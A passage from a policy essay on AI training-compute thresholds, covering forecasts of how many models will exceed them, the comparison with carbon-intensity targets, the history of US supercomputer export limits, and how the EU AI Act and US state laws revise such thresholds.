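Inflection-2.5 is a borderline case. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch estimated 10^25 FLOP instead, because the model outperformed Inflection-2 and Epoch assumed it had taken at least as much compute as that model.

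To forecast how many models will exceed a compute threshold, Kumar and Manning first estimate the compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017–2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of the total. The method reproduces past counts reasonably well. For the end of 2024, it gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the actual count was 24.

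Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the size of the largest training run, then samples from the historical spread of model sizes. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, mainly because spending on it triples annually.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning (median and 90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI (median) |
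|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | over 200 |

The forecasts are close until the end of 2026 and then diverge. Both use Epoch's database of notable models, so they are not independent. Epoch's other scenarios range from about 60 to more than 500 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, depending mostly on how many companies invest and how much. By then, 10^26 FLOP, the frontier in 2025, would be an average amount of compute for a notable model.

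Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) wrote in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the following months. Kumar and Manning's median implies 32 new ones over all of 2026.

The median projection of 165 models is probably too low for the world as a whole. Epoch's database includes only models that count as notable, for example because they are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train, and models far below the compute frontier often don't qualify. In 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Kumar and Manning expect about three models above 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the EU's threshold, by the end of 2028. With the threshold that far below the frontier, Epoch's researchers think the true count could be four times the projection or more, which is well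 over 600 models.

The number of models the EU regulates could be much smaller. Its rules do not cover models available only outside the EU, such as in China. They may also leave out models released before the duties began in August 2025, and some companies may keep models off the European market to avoid them. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may have obligations too.

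### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the compute thresholds governments had written were short-sighted and likely to fail. A threshold assumes that risk rises at some predictable amount of compute, but Hooker thought the relationship was too uncertain and changing too fast for that. Small new models were already beating much larger old ones because of better data and low-compute techniques applied after pre-training. Scaling laws predict a model's average error but not which skills will appear at which scale, so lawmakers have no good basis for choosing a number.

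Heim and Koessler replied the same year that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of a threshold, which they saw as only to filter models for closer examination. They accepted that better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold, but thought its link to a level of risk might weaken gradually rather than abruptly.

Hooker was right that a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. When lawmakers agreed on the EU's threshold in 2023, it was about half the compute used to train GPT-4. Less than two years later, a model well below the threshold was outperforming GPT-4. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also find in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

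The change was also fairly sudden. If Epoch's estimate for reasoning methods is right, a single advance cut the pre-training needed for some tasks by as much as the difference between the EU's threshold and California's. Heim and Koessler had cited estimates that post-training improvements could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but recommended that regulators leave post-training out of the count.

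The filter argument is stronger for the companies at the frontier of capability. In mid-2025, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were all on Epoch's list, so the EU's threshold caught the models that regulators most wanted to examine. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Epoch listed several of these models, including GPT-4.1, partly because it judged that they performed too well to have used less compute, so they are not independent proof that capability requires compute.

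*Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a better reason to expect the filter to keep working at the frontier. It concludes that companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute probably can't make up the difference. Companies with more compute can also copy published ideas, and they run more experiments. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps the smaller company more, but Epoch weakly guesses that this narrows a tenfold gap by several times without closing it. A developer below 10^25 FLOP is therefore unlikely to lead the field while its rivals use 10^26 or more, though the paper does not rule it out.

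However, a lagging model can still be dangerous. If the threshold catches a harmless model, a regulator can examine it and let it go, but nobody is required to examine a dangerous model that the threshold misses. The European Commission can decide to place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category, if it learns of the model in time. The state laws define a frontier model by its operation count alone, so a model like R1 would fall outside them however well it performed.

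van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, uses DeepSeek to make a broader case against compute thresholds. One of her examples is a simple risk-scoring program with which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, with devastating results. No compute threshold would have caught it, and Heim and Koessler would not want one to. They argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, and that other laws should deal with harms of this sort. DeepSeek's models are the harder case for them, because they are general-purpose models of exactly the type the filter is supposed to find.

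Catching too many models is a problem mainly because of the burden on developers. A filter that caught 165 models might be manageable if developers only had to send in a short notification for each one. But the EU attaches all its systemic-risk duties to the same threshold, and a company can escape them only by persuading the Commission that its model does not belong in the category. Under those rules, the developer of a model above the threshold that is no better than GPT-4 has the same duties as the developer of the most capable model in the world.

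## Is the erosion of a compute threshold the opposite of the carbon case?

DeepSeek-R1 outperformed GPT-4 while probably staying below a threshold that GPT-4 exceeded, and China's emissions can rise while the country meets its intensity target. In both cases the law sets one factor of a product and leaves the other free:

emissions = (emissions ÷ GDP) × GDP

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

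Emissions are carbon intensity times GDP, and a model's capability can be written as capability per FLOP times the number of FLOPs. An intensity target sets the ratio, so emissions rise whenever GDP grows faster than carbon intensity falls. A compute threshold sets the number of FLOPs, so the models below it become more capable whenever capability per FLOP improves. In that narrow sense the two rules are opposites. The exact counterpart of a compute threshold in climate policy would be a threshold at some level of GDP, regardless of carbon intensity. The counterpart of an intensity target in AI would be a limit on how much capability a developer may get from each FLOP.

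| | Carbon-intensity target | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in the law | Emissions per unit of GDP | Training compute |
| Factor left free | GDP | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Growth of the free factor | 4.5–5% a year in China | 3 to 20 times a year |
| Time for the free factor to grow tenfold | about 50 years | 9 months to 2 years |

Few writers have compared compute with carbon in print. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) comes closest, but it compares the units, FLOP and tonnes, and does not discuss how either rule goes out of date. Neither it nor the other works discussed below set out the two products side by side, so only the arithmetic supports that comparison.

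The speeds in the table differ enormously, and technical progress also has opposite effects in the two cases. Cleaner technology lowers emissions per unit of GDP, as a carbon regulator wants, while better algorithms raise capability per FLOP, which makes a compute threshold go out of date. Cheap solar panels may still make up for a government's weak carbon target, but an AI regulator can't expect comparable help from technical progress.

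The claim that both rules fail for the same reason depends on these premises:

- the product is what matters, and neither factor matters except through it;
- the free factor keeps growing;
- people do not adjust the controlled factor to get around the rule.

### Is the product what matters?

For carbon it is, almost exactly, since the climate responds to the total number of tonnes that the world has emitted.

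The case for effective compute is less clean. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks, capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, can be rewritten as

capability = k × ln(training compute × e^(b/k))

The expression in brackets is training compute multiplied by an efficiency term. If better algorithms and data raise only b, capability depends only on that product, and a developer with a tenth of the compute can reach the same capability with ten times the efficiency. But Ho and colleagues also consider that progress might raise k, the amount that extra compute adds. The efficiency term would then depend on the size of the run. If k rose by a tenth, for example, a run with 100 times as much compute as another would get an efficiency gain 1.6 times as large (100^0.1). They leave testing this to future work.

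*GATE* (2025) is a model of AI's economic effects, patterned on the integrated assessment models that climate economists use. It relies on effective compute but acknowledges that the concept combines several things in one number. Some training steps must run one after another, so a FLOP on an additional chip is not always worth as much as a FLOP on a faster chip. Progress may also reduce the cost of existing capabilities faster than it produces new ones, and effective compute does not distinguish the two. *GATE* keeps the concept as a useful simplification, noting that major AI companies use it in their planning.

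The product of training compute and its efficiency also leaves out inference, the running of a finished model, which may spend hours working on an answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, lists among the weaknesses of training compute that developers are shifting compute from training to inference.

So the premise is roughly true, and most accurate for runs of similar size. That is good enough for a threshold, because the models of concern fall below it by no more than a factor of ten or so.

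### Does the free factor keep growing?

GDP usually grows, but when it shrinks, an intensity target becomes stricter. Algorithmic efficiency does not fall in this way, because developers can keep using a better method once it is public. A fixed compute threshold can therefore stay equally strict or loosen, but it does not tighten by itself. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

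Algorithmic progress could speed up or slow down. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, including regulatory ones, to slow it if the most valuable inventions bring large gains only in large training runs. Such inventions seem only modestly useful in small experiments, so researchers with little compute might overlook them. In most industries, ideas also become harder to find over time, and steady progress takes more and more researchers.

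AI systems that help with AI research push the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that progress would speed up without any additional people or chips if each one-unit gain on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much faster engineers report working, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though the paper finds that it has been rising. A compute threshold that now goes out of date in a year or two could therefore do so faster, and economists have no similar worry about GDP.

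### Does the controlled factor respond to the rule?

This is the weakest premise in both cases. China's government changed what its intensity figure counts, which made the reported cut larger. AI developers cannot redefine a FLOP, but Christoph warns that they could split their work into pieces that each stay below a threshold.

Heim and Koessler, who think compute is hard to cheat on, describe algorithmic progress as a gradual improvement in techniques, not as evasion. That describes developers' motives fairly, but progress also makes evasion easier. A developer that wants to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could instead wait until 10^25 gives the same result. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the wait is about eight months, and if it falls twentyfold, about three. Some companies would accept that delay to avoid the EU's duties, particularly those not trying to lead.

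The free factor may respond as well. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American export controls on chips gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to become efficient, with DeepSeek as the main example. A legal threshold gives developers a much weaker incentive than a chip shortage does, since they can cross it by accepting some duties. Bornstein and Bedi's argument is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' argument that scarce compute slows progress, because a single company with few chips can borrow ideas that others discovered with many, but there is less to borrow if everyone is short of chips.

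Greater efficiency can also make developers want more compute. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies this to models that reason at length, whose answers keep improving with more compute. It predicts that developers would put the gains into longer reasoning and wider use even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times. The paper is about energy use, but the same logic applies to training. The richest developers have used their efficiency gains for larger training runs as well as better ones, so they pass a fixed threshold by a growing margin.

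### Where tonnes and FLOP differ

An intensity target limits an outcome, while a compute threshold only triggers duties. A fixed threshold was supposed to limit the effective compute of models that companies don't have to report to any regulator. Unlike extra tonnes of carbon, growth in that quantity harms nobody by itself, but it makes a dangerous model more likely to reach the public before anyone outside the company has examined it.

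Pollution law has a closer parallel to the compute threshold than carbon-intensity targets. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the US Environmental Protection Agency classes a source of pollution as "major" if it emits 100 tons a year. This fixed threshold holds up better than a compute threshold because a ton of a given pollutant does not become more harmful each year as factories improve.

Emissions can also be added together, so ten power stations that emit a million tonnes each affect the climate as much as one that emits ten million. Ten models trained with 10^24 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^25, because none of them can do what the larger one can. A company that divides its emissions between two factories therefore leaves the national total unchanged, but one that manages to divide a training run into separately counted parts may escape the law altogether. Capabilities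 are also harder to limit than emissions because a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, whereas each additional tonne of CO2 takes more fuel.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the danger of an AI model depends on who can use it, what they want and how well others can protect themselves. Better flood defences reduce the harm from every tonne alike, whether it came from a steelworks or a family car. The same hacking skill, however, may be useful in a software company's security team and dangerous in a criminal group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the related criticism that training compute doesn't reflect how companies distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.

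Heim and Koessler conclude that algorithmic progress determines only the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall to keep covering the same risk. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, or if society learns to cope, the threshold could fall more slowly, and in some circumstances it could even rise. For example, GLM-5.3's ability to turn published security fixes into attacks is useful to criminals mainly in the days before users install the fix, so faster updates would remove much of the danger without any change in the model. A climate limit set in tonnes does not have this complication.

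Finally, algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than GDP. Statistical offices measure GDP every quarter using international standards, and a 1% revision makes the news. No statistical office measures algorithmic efficiency. A few researchers infer it afterwards from models whose developers publish little, and their estimates differ widely.

Heim and Koessler write that before using effective compute in law, a regulator would have to choose a test, decide when in development to run it, and say which ways of prompting the model are allowed. If the test were a benchmark, a company could train its model to do badly on it and remain good at everything else. Publishing the results could also reveal a company's methods to its rivals. Heim and Koessler suggest that a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI, but they recommend against using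 it for regulation for now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks the leading companies to release a set of numbers, first among them how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies.

Training compute is easy to measure, and Christoph points out that cloud companies already meter and bill it. China's target, by contrast, limits carbon intensity, an obscure statistic, and leaves GDP, a familiar one, unconstrained.

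### Who has compared compute with carbon?

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a system modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period and sell permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so a company with weak safeguards might need permits for 2 × 10^26 FLOP to do a 10^26 FLOP run. He warns against taking the analogy too far, writing that "compute is not harm". He expects permits to work alongside evaluations and incident reports.

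He also argues that trading avoids rigid rules that technology makes outdated. That seems wrong for a cap counted in FLOP. Trading moves permits to whoever values them most, but it does not change what a FLOP can do. If efficiency rises tenfold, an unchanged cap allows ten times the effective compute, just as an unchanged threshold does. The multiplier could correct this if evaluators raised it as models became more capable, but the correction would then come mostly from testing the models rather than from trading. A total cap also does not prevent one rich developer from buying enough permits for the largest run in history.

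Bornstein and Bedi want cap-and-trade for a different purpose, to cut AI's emissions and help smaller companies. Their system covers inference but not training. A company's annual allowance of electrical power would equal its FLOP multiplied by a benchmark for power per FLOP and an adjustment factor, which is in effect an intensity target. If a company's FLOP doubled while the benchmark fell by 20%, its allowance would rise by 60%. They criticise other permit schemes for letting total emissions rise in a growing economy, but their own formula also allows this unless the regulator fixes the total. Their proof that companies would use fewer FLOP assumes that each allowance is fixed, but under the formula it rises with the company's FLOP.

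Other writers mention the idea briefly or choose another comparison. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey, says that cap-and-trade for FLOP needs pilot schemes to test whether it is feasible. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares the risks of AI and climate change, which could both be global, catastrophic and irreversible, and argues that even a small chance of disaster justifies acting early. It does not discuss limiting compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with uranium, another physical input that governments can detect, count and withhold. They list algorithmic progress among the limits of the approach. Uranium is a poor guide on this point, because the amount a bomb needs does not fall several-fold every year.

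The most ambitious proposal is a 2026 scenario called Plan A, in which countries limit their total production of robots and computing power. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes its tradable permits, which are sold to the highest bidder, with the proceeds paid to citizens. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives the limit as fourfold growth a year, which would allow the United States 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion NVIDIA H100 chips by 2032. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from additional training compute. It is the only proposal here that tries to restrain both compute and algorithmic progress, though its designers concede that algorithms are information and hard to stop from spreading.

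## Have regulators kept technical thresholds up to date?

The EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53 each assigned someone to keep the compute threshold current, but none has yet led to a revised one. US export controls have a longer record. From 1991, officials limited sales of computers to other countries according to the machines' speed. They raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, and in 2006 they stopped using the unit in which it was measured.

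The export limit determined when a seller needed a licence, so it could block a sale, which no AI threshold does. It also measured a machine's speed rather than the total computation in a training run. But officials faced the same problem of a fixed number in a fast-moving industry.

### A thousandfold rise

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, reports that the two countries at first worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a general limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The MTOPS formula estimated a machine's maximum speed, counting both floating-point and other operations and adjusting for the length of the numbers it handled.

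In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan, and could sell almost nothing to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The dispute was over the limit for tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The values below come mostly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress. The limits before 1996 were not specific to tier 3.

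| Change | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 agreement | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new unit) | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new unit) |

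The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited continuing progress in the computer industry as the reason for raising the threshold to 28,000, and the bureau's January 2001 rule gave much the same reason for raising it to 85,000.

The nearly thousandfold rise over eight years came in very uneven steps, so the average of about 2.4-fold a year overstates how steadily regulators kept pace. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half.

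### Between what officials can control and what is dangerous

Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether a limit made sense. Export controls on computers rest on three premises: some important military problems need powerful computers, some hostile countries could work on those problems, and governments can control the machines. If all three hold, there is a range of sensible limits.

The lowest useful limit on computer exports is the power of the best computer a hostile country can get anyway, by building it or by buying it through channels nobody can police. A lower limit burdens sellers without keeping those computers from hostile countries. The highest useful limit is the least computing power that a dangerous use requires, because a higher limit would allow the sale of computers capable of that use. If the lowest useful limit rises above the highest, no limit is worth having.

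To find the bottom of the range, Goodman and colleagues looked at each type of computer's power, size, price, sales numbers, sales channels and ease of upgrading. They put the bottom at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. For the top, they found one group of military research and design tasks that needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which needed at least about 10,000, included defending ships against cruise missiles and forecasting weather precisely enough for military operations.

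So in 1995 there was a usable gap between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The study forecast that the lower end would pass the level needed for the research tasks by 1997 and for the operational ones before 2000. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses were already possible on computers nobody could control, or soon would be. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, critics of the controls often cited the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed on a 958 MTOPS machine.

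The study advised the government to choose a number near one end of the range, depending on how cautious it wanted to be, and to repeat the exercise at least once a year with an open method and reliable data. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls still viable but much weaker. It had become difficult to name an extremely important use that a hostile country could pursue and that required a computer governments could control.

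In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the executive branch for Congress, criticized the 1995 study for offering no empirical support for calling a computer uncontrollable. For example, the study had said that machines become difficult to track somewhere between 200 units and several thousand. The study also considered only American military uses, because the government had not collected data on how other countries used their computers. Officials could not explain the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers, which was well below the level their own study had called uncontrollable.

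Even the facts about availability were open to dispute. When the Commerce Department released the follow-up study, it announced that the 1995 forecast had proved correct and that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997. GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily get such machines from foreign suppliers without restrictions, since Japan, Germany and Britain had similar export controls. Both statements can be true, because companies were selling the machines widely, but most of those companies were American or had to follow comparable rules. Availability therefore depended partly on the controls themselves.

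The test also applies to AI, with some changes. The top of the range becomes the least compute needed to train a model with a dangerous skill. The bottom becomes the level at which a threshold would cover more models than a regulator can examine. In the 1990s the range shrank mainly because improvements in ordinary computers raised the bottom. With AI, growing budgets raise the bottom and better algorithms lower the top, so the range can shrink from both ends.

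### Who asked for the revisions

Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry applied a great deal of pressure. Rules written for supercomputers had come to cover desktop workstations, and when Bill Clinton visited Silicon Valley after his election, an employee of a workstation maker asked him to lift the limit.

The loosening of export controls in January 1996 cut the number of export licences for computers from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military or civilian, which is not easy in China. In the most serious case, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

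In November 1997 Congress reversed part of the change. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the president could raise that level only by sending Congress a justification and then waiting six months. The justification had to cover:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one;
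- every significant military use of such computers;
- the effect of those uses on national security.

Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the two justification reports sent that year covered only some military uses and did not explain how those uses would affect American security. GAO had testified to Congress earlier that year that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two concepts the decisions depended on.

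The rise to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 is the clearest example of a threshold raised on weak evidence. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president's report to Congress then predicted that servers built from 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys made such a server. None of the others planned to introduce one that year, and some did not plan to make one at all. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

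The State Department conceded that the report had shortcomings but still thought the decision was right, because buyers could link smaller computers together. That may well be true, and a formal study might have produced the same number. But a regulator that learns about the market only from the companies it regulates cannot tell when they are wrong. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the next report also fell short of the three requirements. The duty to justify each revision thus created paperwork and delay for nearly a decade without producing the analysis Congress wanted.

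Each of these revisions raised the limit, as companies had asked. An AI threshold that followed algorithmic progress would have to fall, unless society became better at coping with the dangers. No developer has an obvious commercial reason to ask for a lower threshold, so the industry pressure that eventually raised the export limit would not move an AI threshold in the same way.

### When the unit went out of date

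Raising the limit did not help with computers that buyers assembled themselves. According to GAO, by 2000 people were linking ordinary machines into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for tier 3 was 28,000. Each machine in the cluster was legal to export. Scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said that people in many countries, including China and India, knew how to build clusters, though running one was harder than building it. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was less capable than a single supercomputer, while the State Department argued that clusters had made control ineffective.

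Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, all recommended dropping MTOPS. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful measure, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. The replacement took effect more than five years after GAO's recommendation.

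The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts only floating-point arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second. Officials multiply the result by 0.9 for vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other computers. A vector machine therefore reached the new limit of 0.75 at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives two reasons for replacing MTOPS. MTOPS also counted operations on shorter numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in bulk for sound and video, and this could make those processors look up to twice as good at scientific work as they were. MTOPS also treated a large group of cheap processors as equal to a specialised machine that mattered much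 more for weapons research.

This change is the best argument in the record for letting people revise a rule. The Defense and Energy departments ran tests, worked out which machines were important to their weapons programmes, and found a better measure. A formula that raised the MTOPS limit each year in line with the computer market would have updated the limit but kept the wrong unit.

Officials did not keep the lower thresholds elsewhere in the regulations up to date. One provision exempted computers below 500 MTOPS from a special procedure for licences to countries accused of supporting terrorism. The bureau admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it as they raised the main limit. Another provision still had a limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s, although new desktop computers by then ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Officials converted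 this limit into the new unit, as 0.00001 weighted teraflops, instead of deleting it.

The new unit needed revising too, and revisions went through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods and then put them into national law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) adopted changes a year after the group agreed to them in December 2002. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised a computer limit nine months after the group agreed to the change in December 2015. Part of the December 2021 agreement took effect only in February 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023). The group meets every December, so a change that missed one meeting could wait nearly two years to take effect.

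AI may already have something like the clustering problem. Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note from the time of Executive Order 14110, describes a method in which several models see one another's answers before producing a final one. Researchers combined six openly available models in this way and beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on a test of how well models follow instructions. The firm thought it unclear how a training-compute threshold would apply to such a system. Lowering the threshold would not settle this, because regulators would still have to decide which models' compute to add together. The example is weaker than a cluster of computers, since one test of instruction-following is little evidence of dangerous skills.

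### The EU's power to amend

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power granted in a law. It may also supplement the threshold with benchmarks and other indicators. Under Article 97, the delegated act would take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objected within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

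That is much faster than passing a new law. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a capability by a factor of 3 to 20 a year, the range that looked defensible earlier, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 during a three-month wait. The delay before the Commission decides to act can have a much larger effect. Lawmakers agreed on 10^25 FLOP nearly three years ago, and even at threefold a year, the compute needed has fallen more than twentyfold since then.

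Article 51(3) says "shall", but only "when necessary", and it sets no date or method for deciding when that is. The American rules similarly never defined "widely available".

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) described an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but put the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models first. It also lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk, and it was unclear whether they could still be adopted in 2026. These criteria would presumably classify models by something other than training compute. If so, the Commission was giving more attention to the compute threshold than to the main alternative.

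In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. He saw a conflict between keeping the rules adaptable and keeping them predictable for companies. Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 in late July, shortly before the Commission's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026.

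The Commission can get technical advice from its own research service, the Joint Research Centre. A scientific panel of independent experts, set up under the Act, also advises on which models to class as having systemic risk and can alert the Commission to particular ones. Neither body can change the threshold. Member governments want an update but can make one only by amending the Act together with Parliament, and negotiating an amendment takes much longer than adopting a delegated act.

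### A provisional number that spread

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations that applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models developers had to report. The order required the secretary to update that definition regularly. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, an early attempt to vary the threshold with the type of danger.

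The Commerce Department gave the work to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had spent years revising the limit on computer exports. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 figure and would have made developers report every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau issued a final rule, so the department never used the updating clause to change the threshold.

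The order is no longer in effect, but three state statutes now use the threshold it had treated as temporary. The statutes did not adopt, in the same form, the order's clause directing someone to replace that threshold.

State legislatures have kept more control over thresholds than the president did. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send any recommended changes to the legislature, which decides whether to adopt them. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have gone further by letting a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation.

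If the department recommends a new threshold on the last permitted day and lawmakers pass a bill in their 2027 session, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 12 in that time, which is more than the ratio of California's threshold to the EU's. An urgent bill could take effect at once but needs a two-thirds majority.

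Under New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, changing the threshold is also primarily the legislature's job, since an agency's rules cannot normally override a statute. Lawmakers can act quickly, as New York did when it enacted its amended version about three months after Governor Hochul signed the original. But that was a bargain over the whole law, and a yearly adjustment to a technical definition is a much lower priority for a legislature. Three states would also have to make the same adjustment to keep their laws aligned, and companies would lobby against one state acting alone.

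### What revision costs

Developers have a fair complaint about frequent changes to compute thresholds. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and if lawmakers halved the threshold during a run, a company could face duties it had not prepared for. Lawmakers can remove most of this risk by announcing a new threshold in advance and applying it only to runs that begin after a set date. Smaller companies benefit more from such notice.

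Delay and lobbying are harder to fix. A regulator must rely on developers for information about their methods, as Commerce officials relied on computer makers in 2001. It also risks blame if the threshold proves too low, because companies will complain about the expense, whereas nobody may notice a model missed because the threshold was too high. These pressures push regulators to leave the threshold alone or raise it, regardless of the evidence.

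An automatic formula would avoid some of the lobbying once lawmakers had chosen it, but it would keep the assumptions they had built into it. The 2006 change of unit shows why that could be a problem. Something similar may be happening with AI as developers move compute into answering questions, because training thresholds don't count that compute. Tests of what models can do might help officials notice such a shift, and the Commission could act on the results by using its power to add benchmarks.

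In 1995, Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the thresholds for computers every year, using a method that outsiders could check and repeat. California has adopted the yearly review, but its technology department can only recommend changes. The Commission can change its threshold but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so. Adopting a delegated act on a fixed date each year and publishing the evidence for it would come close to the 1995 advice, and Article 51(3) already allows this.

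## Should a compute threshold move by formula, and in which direction?

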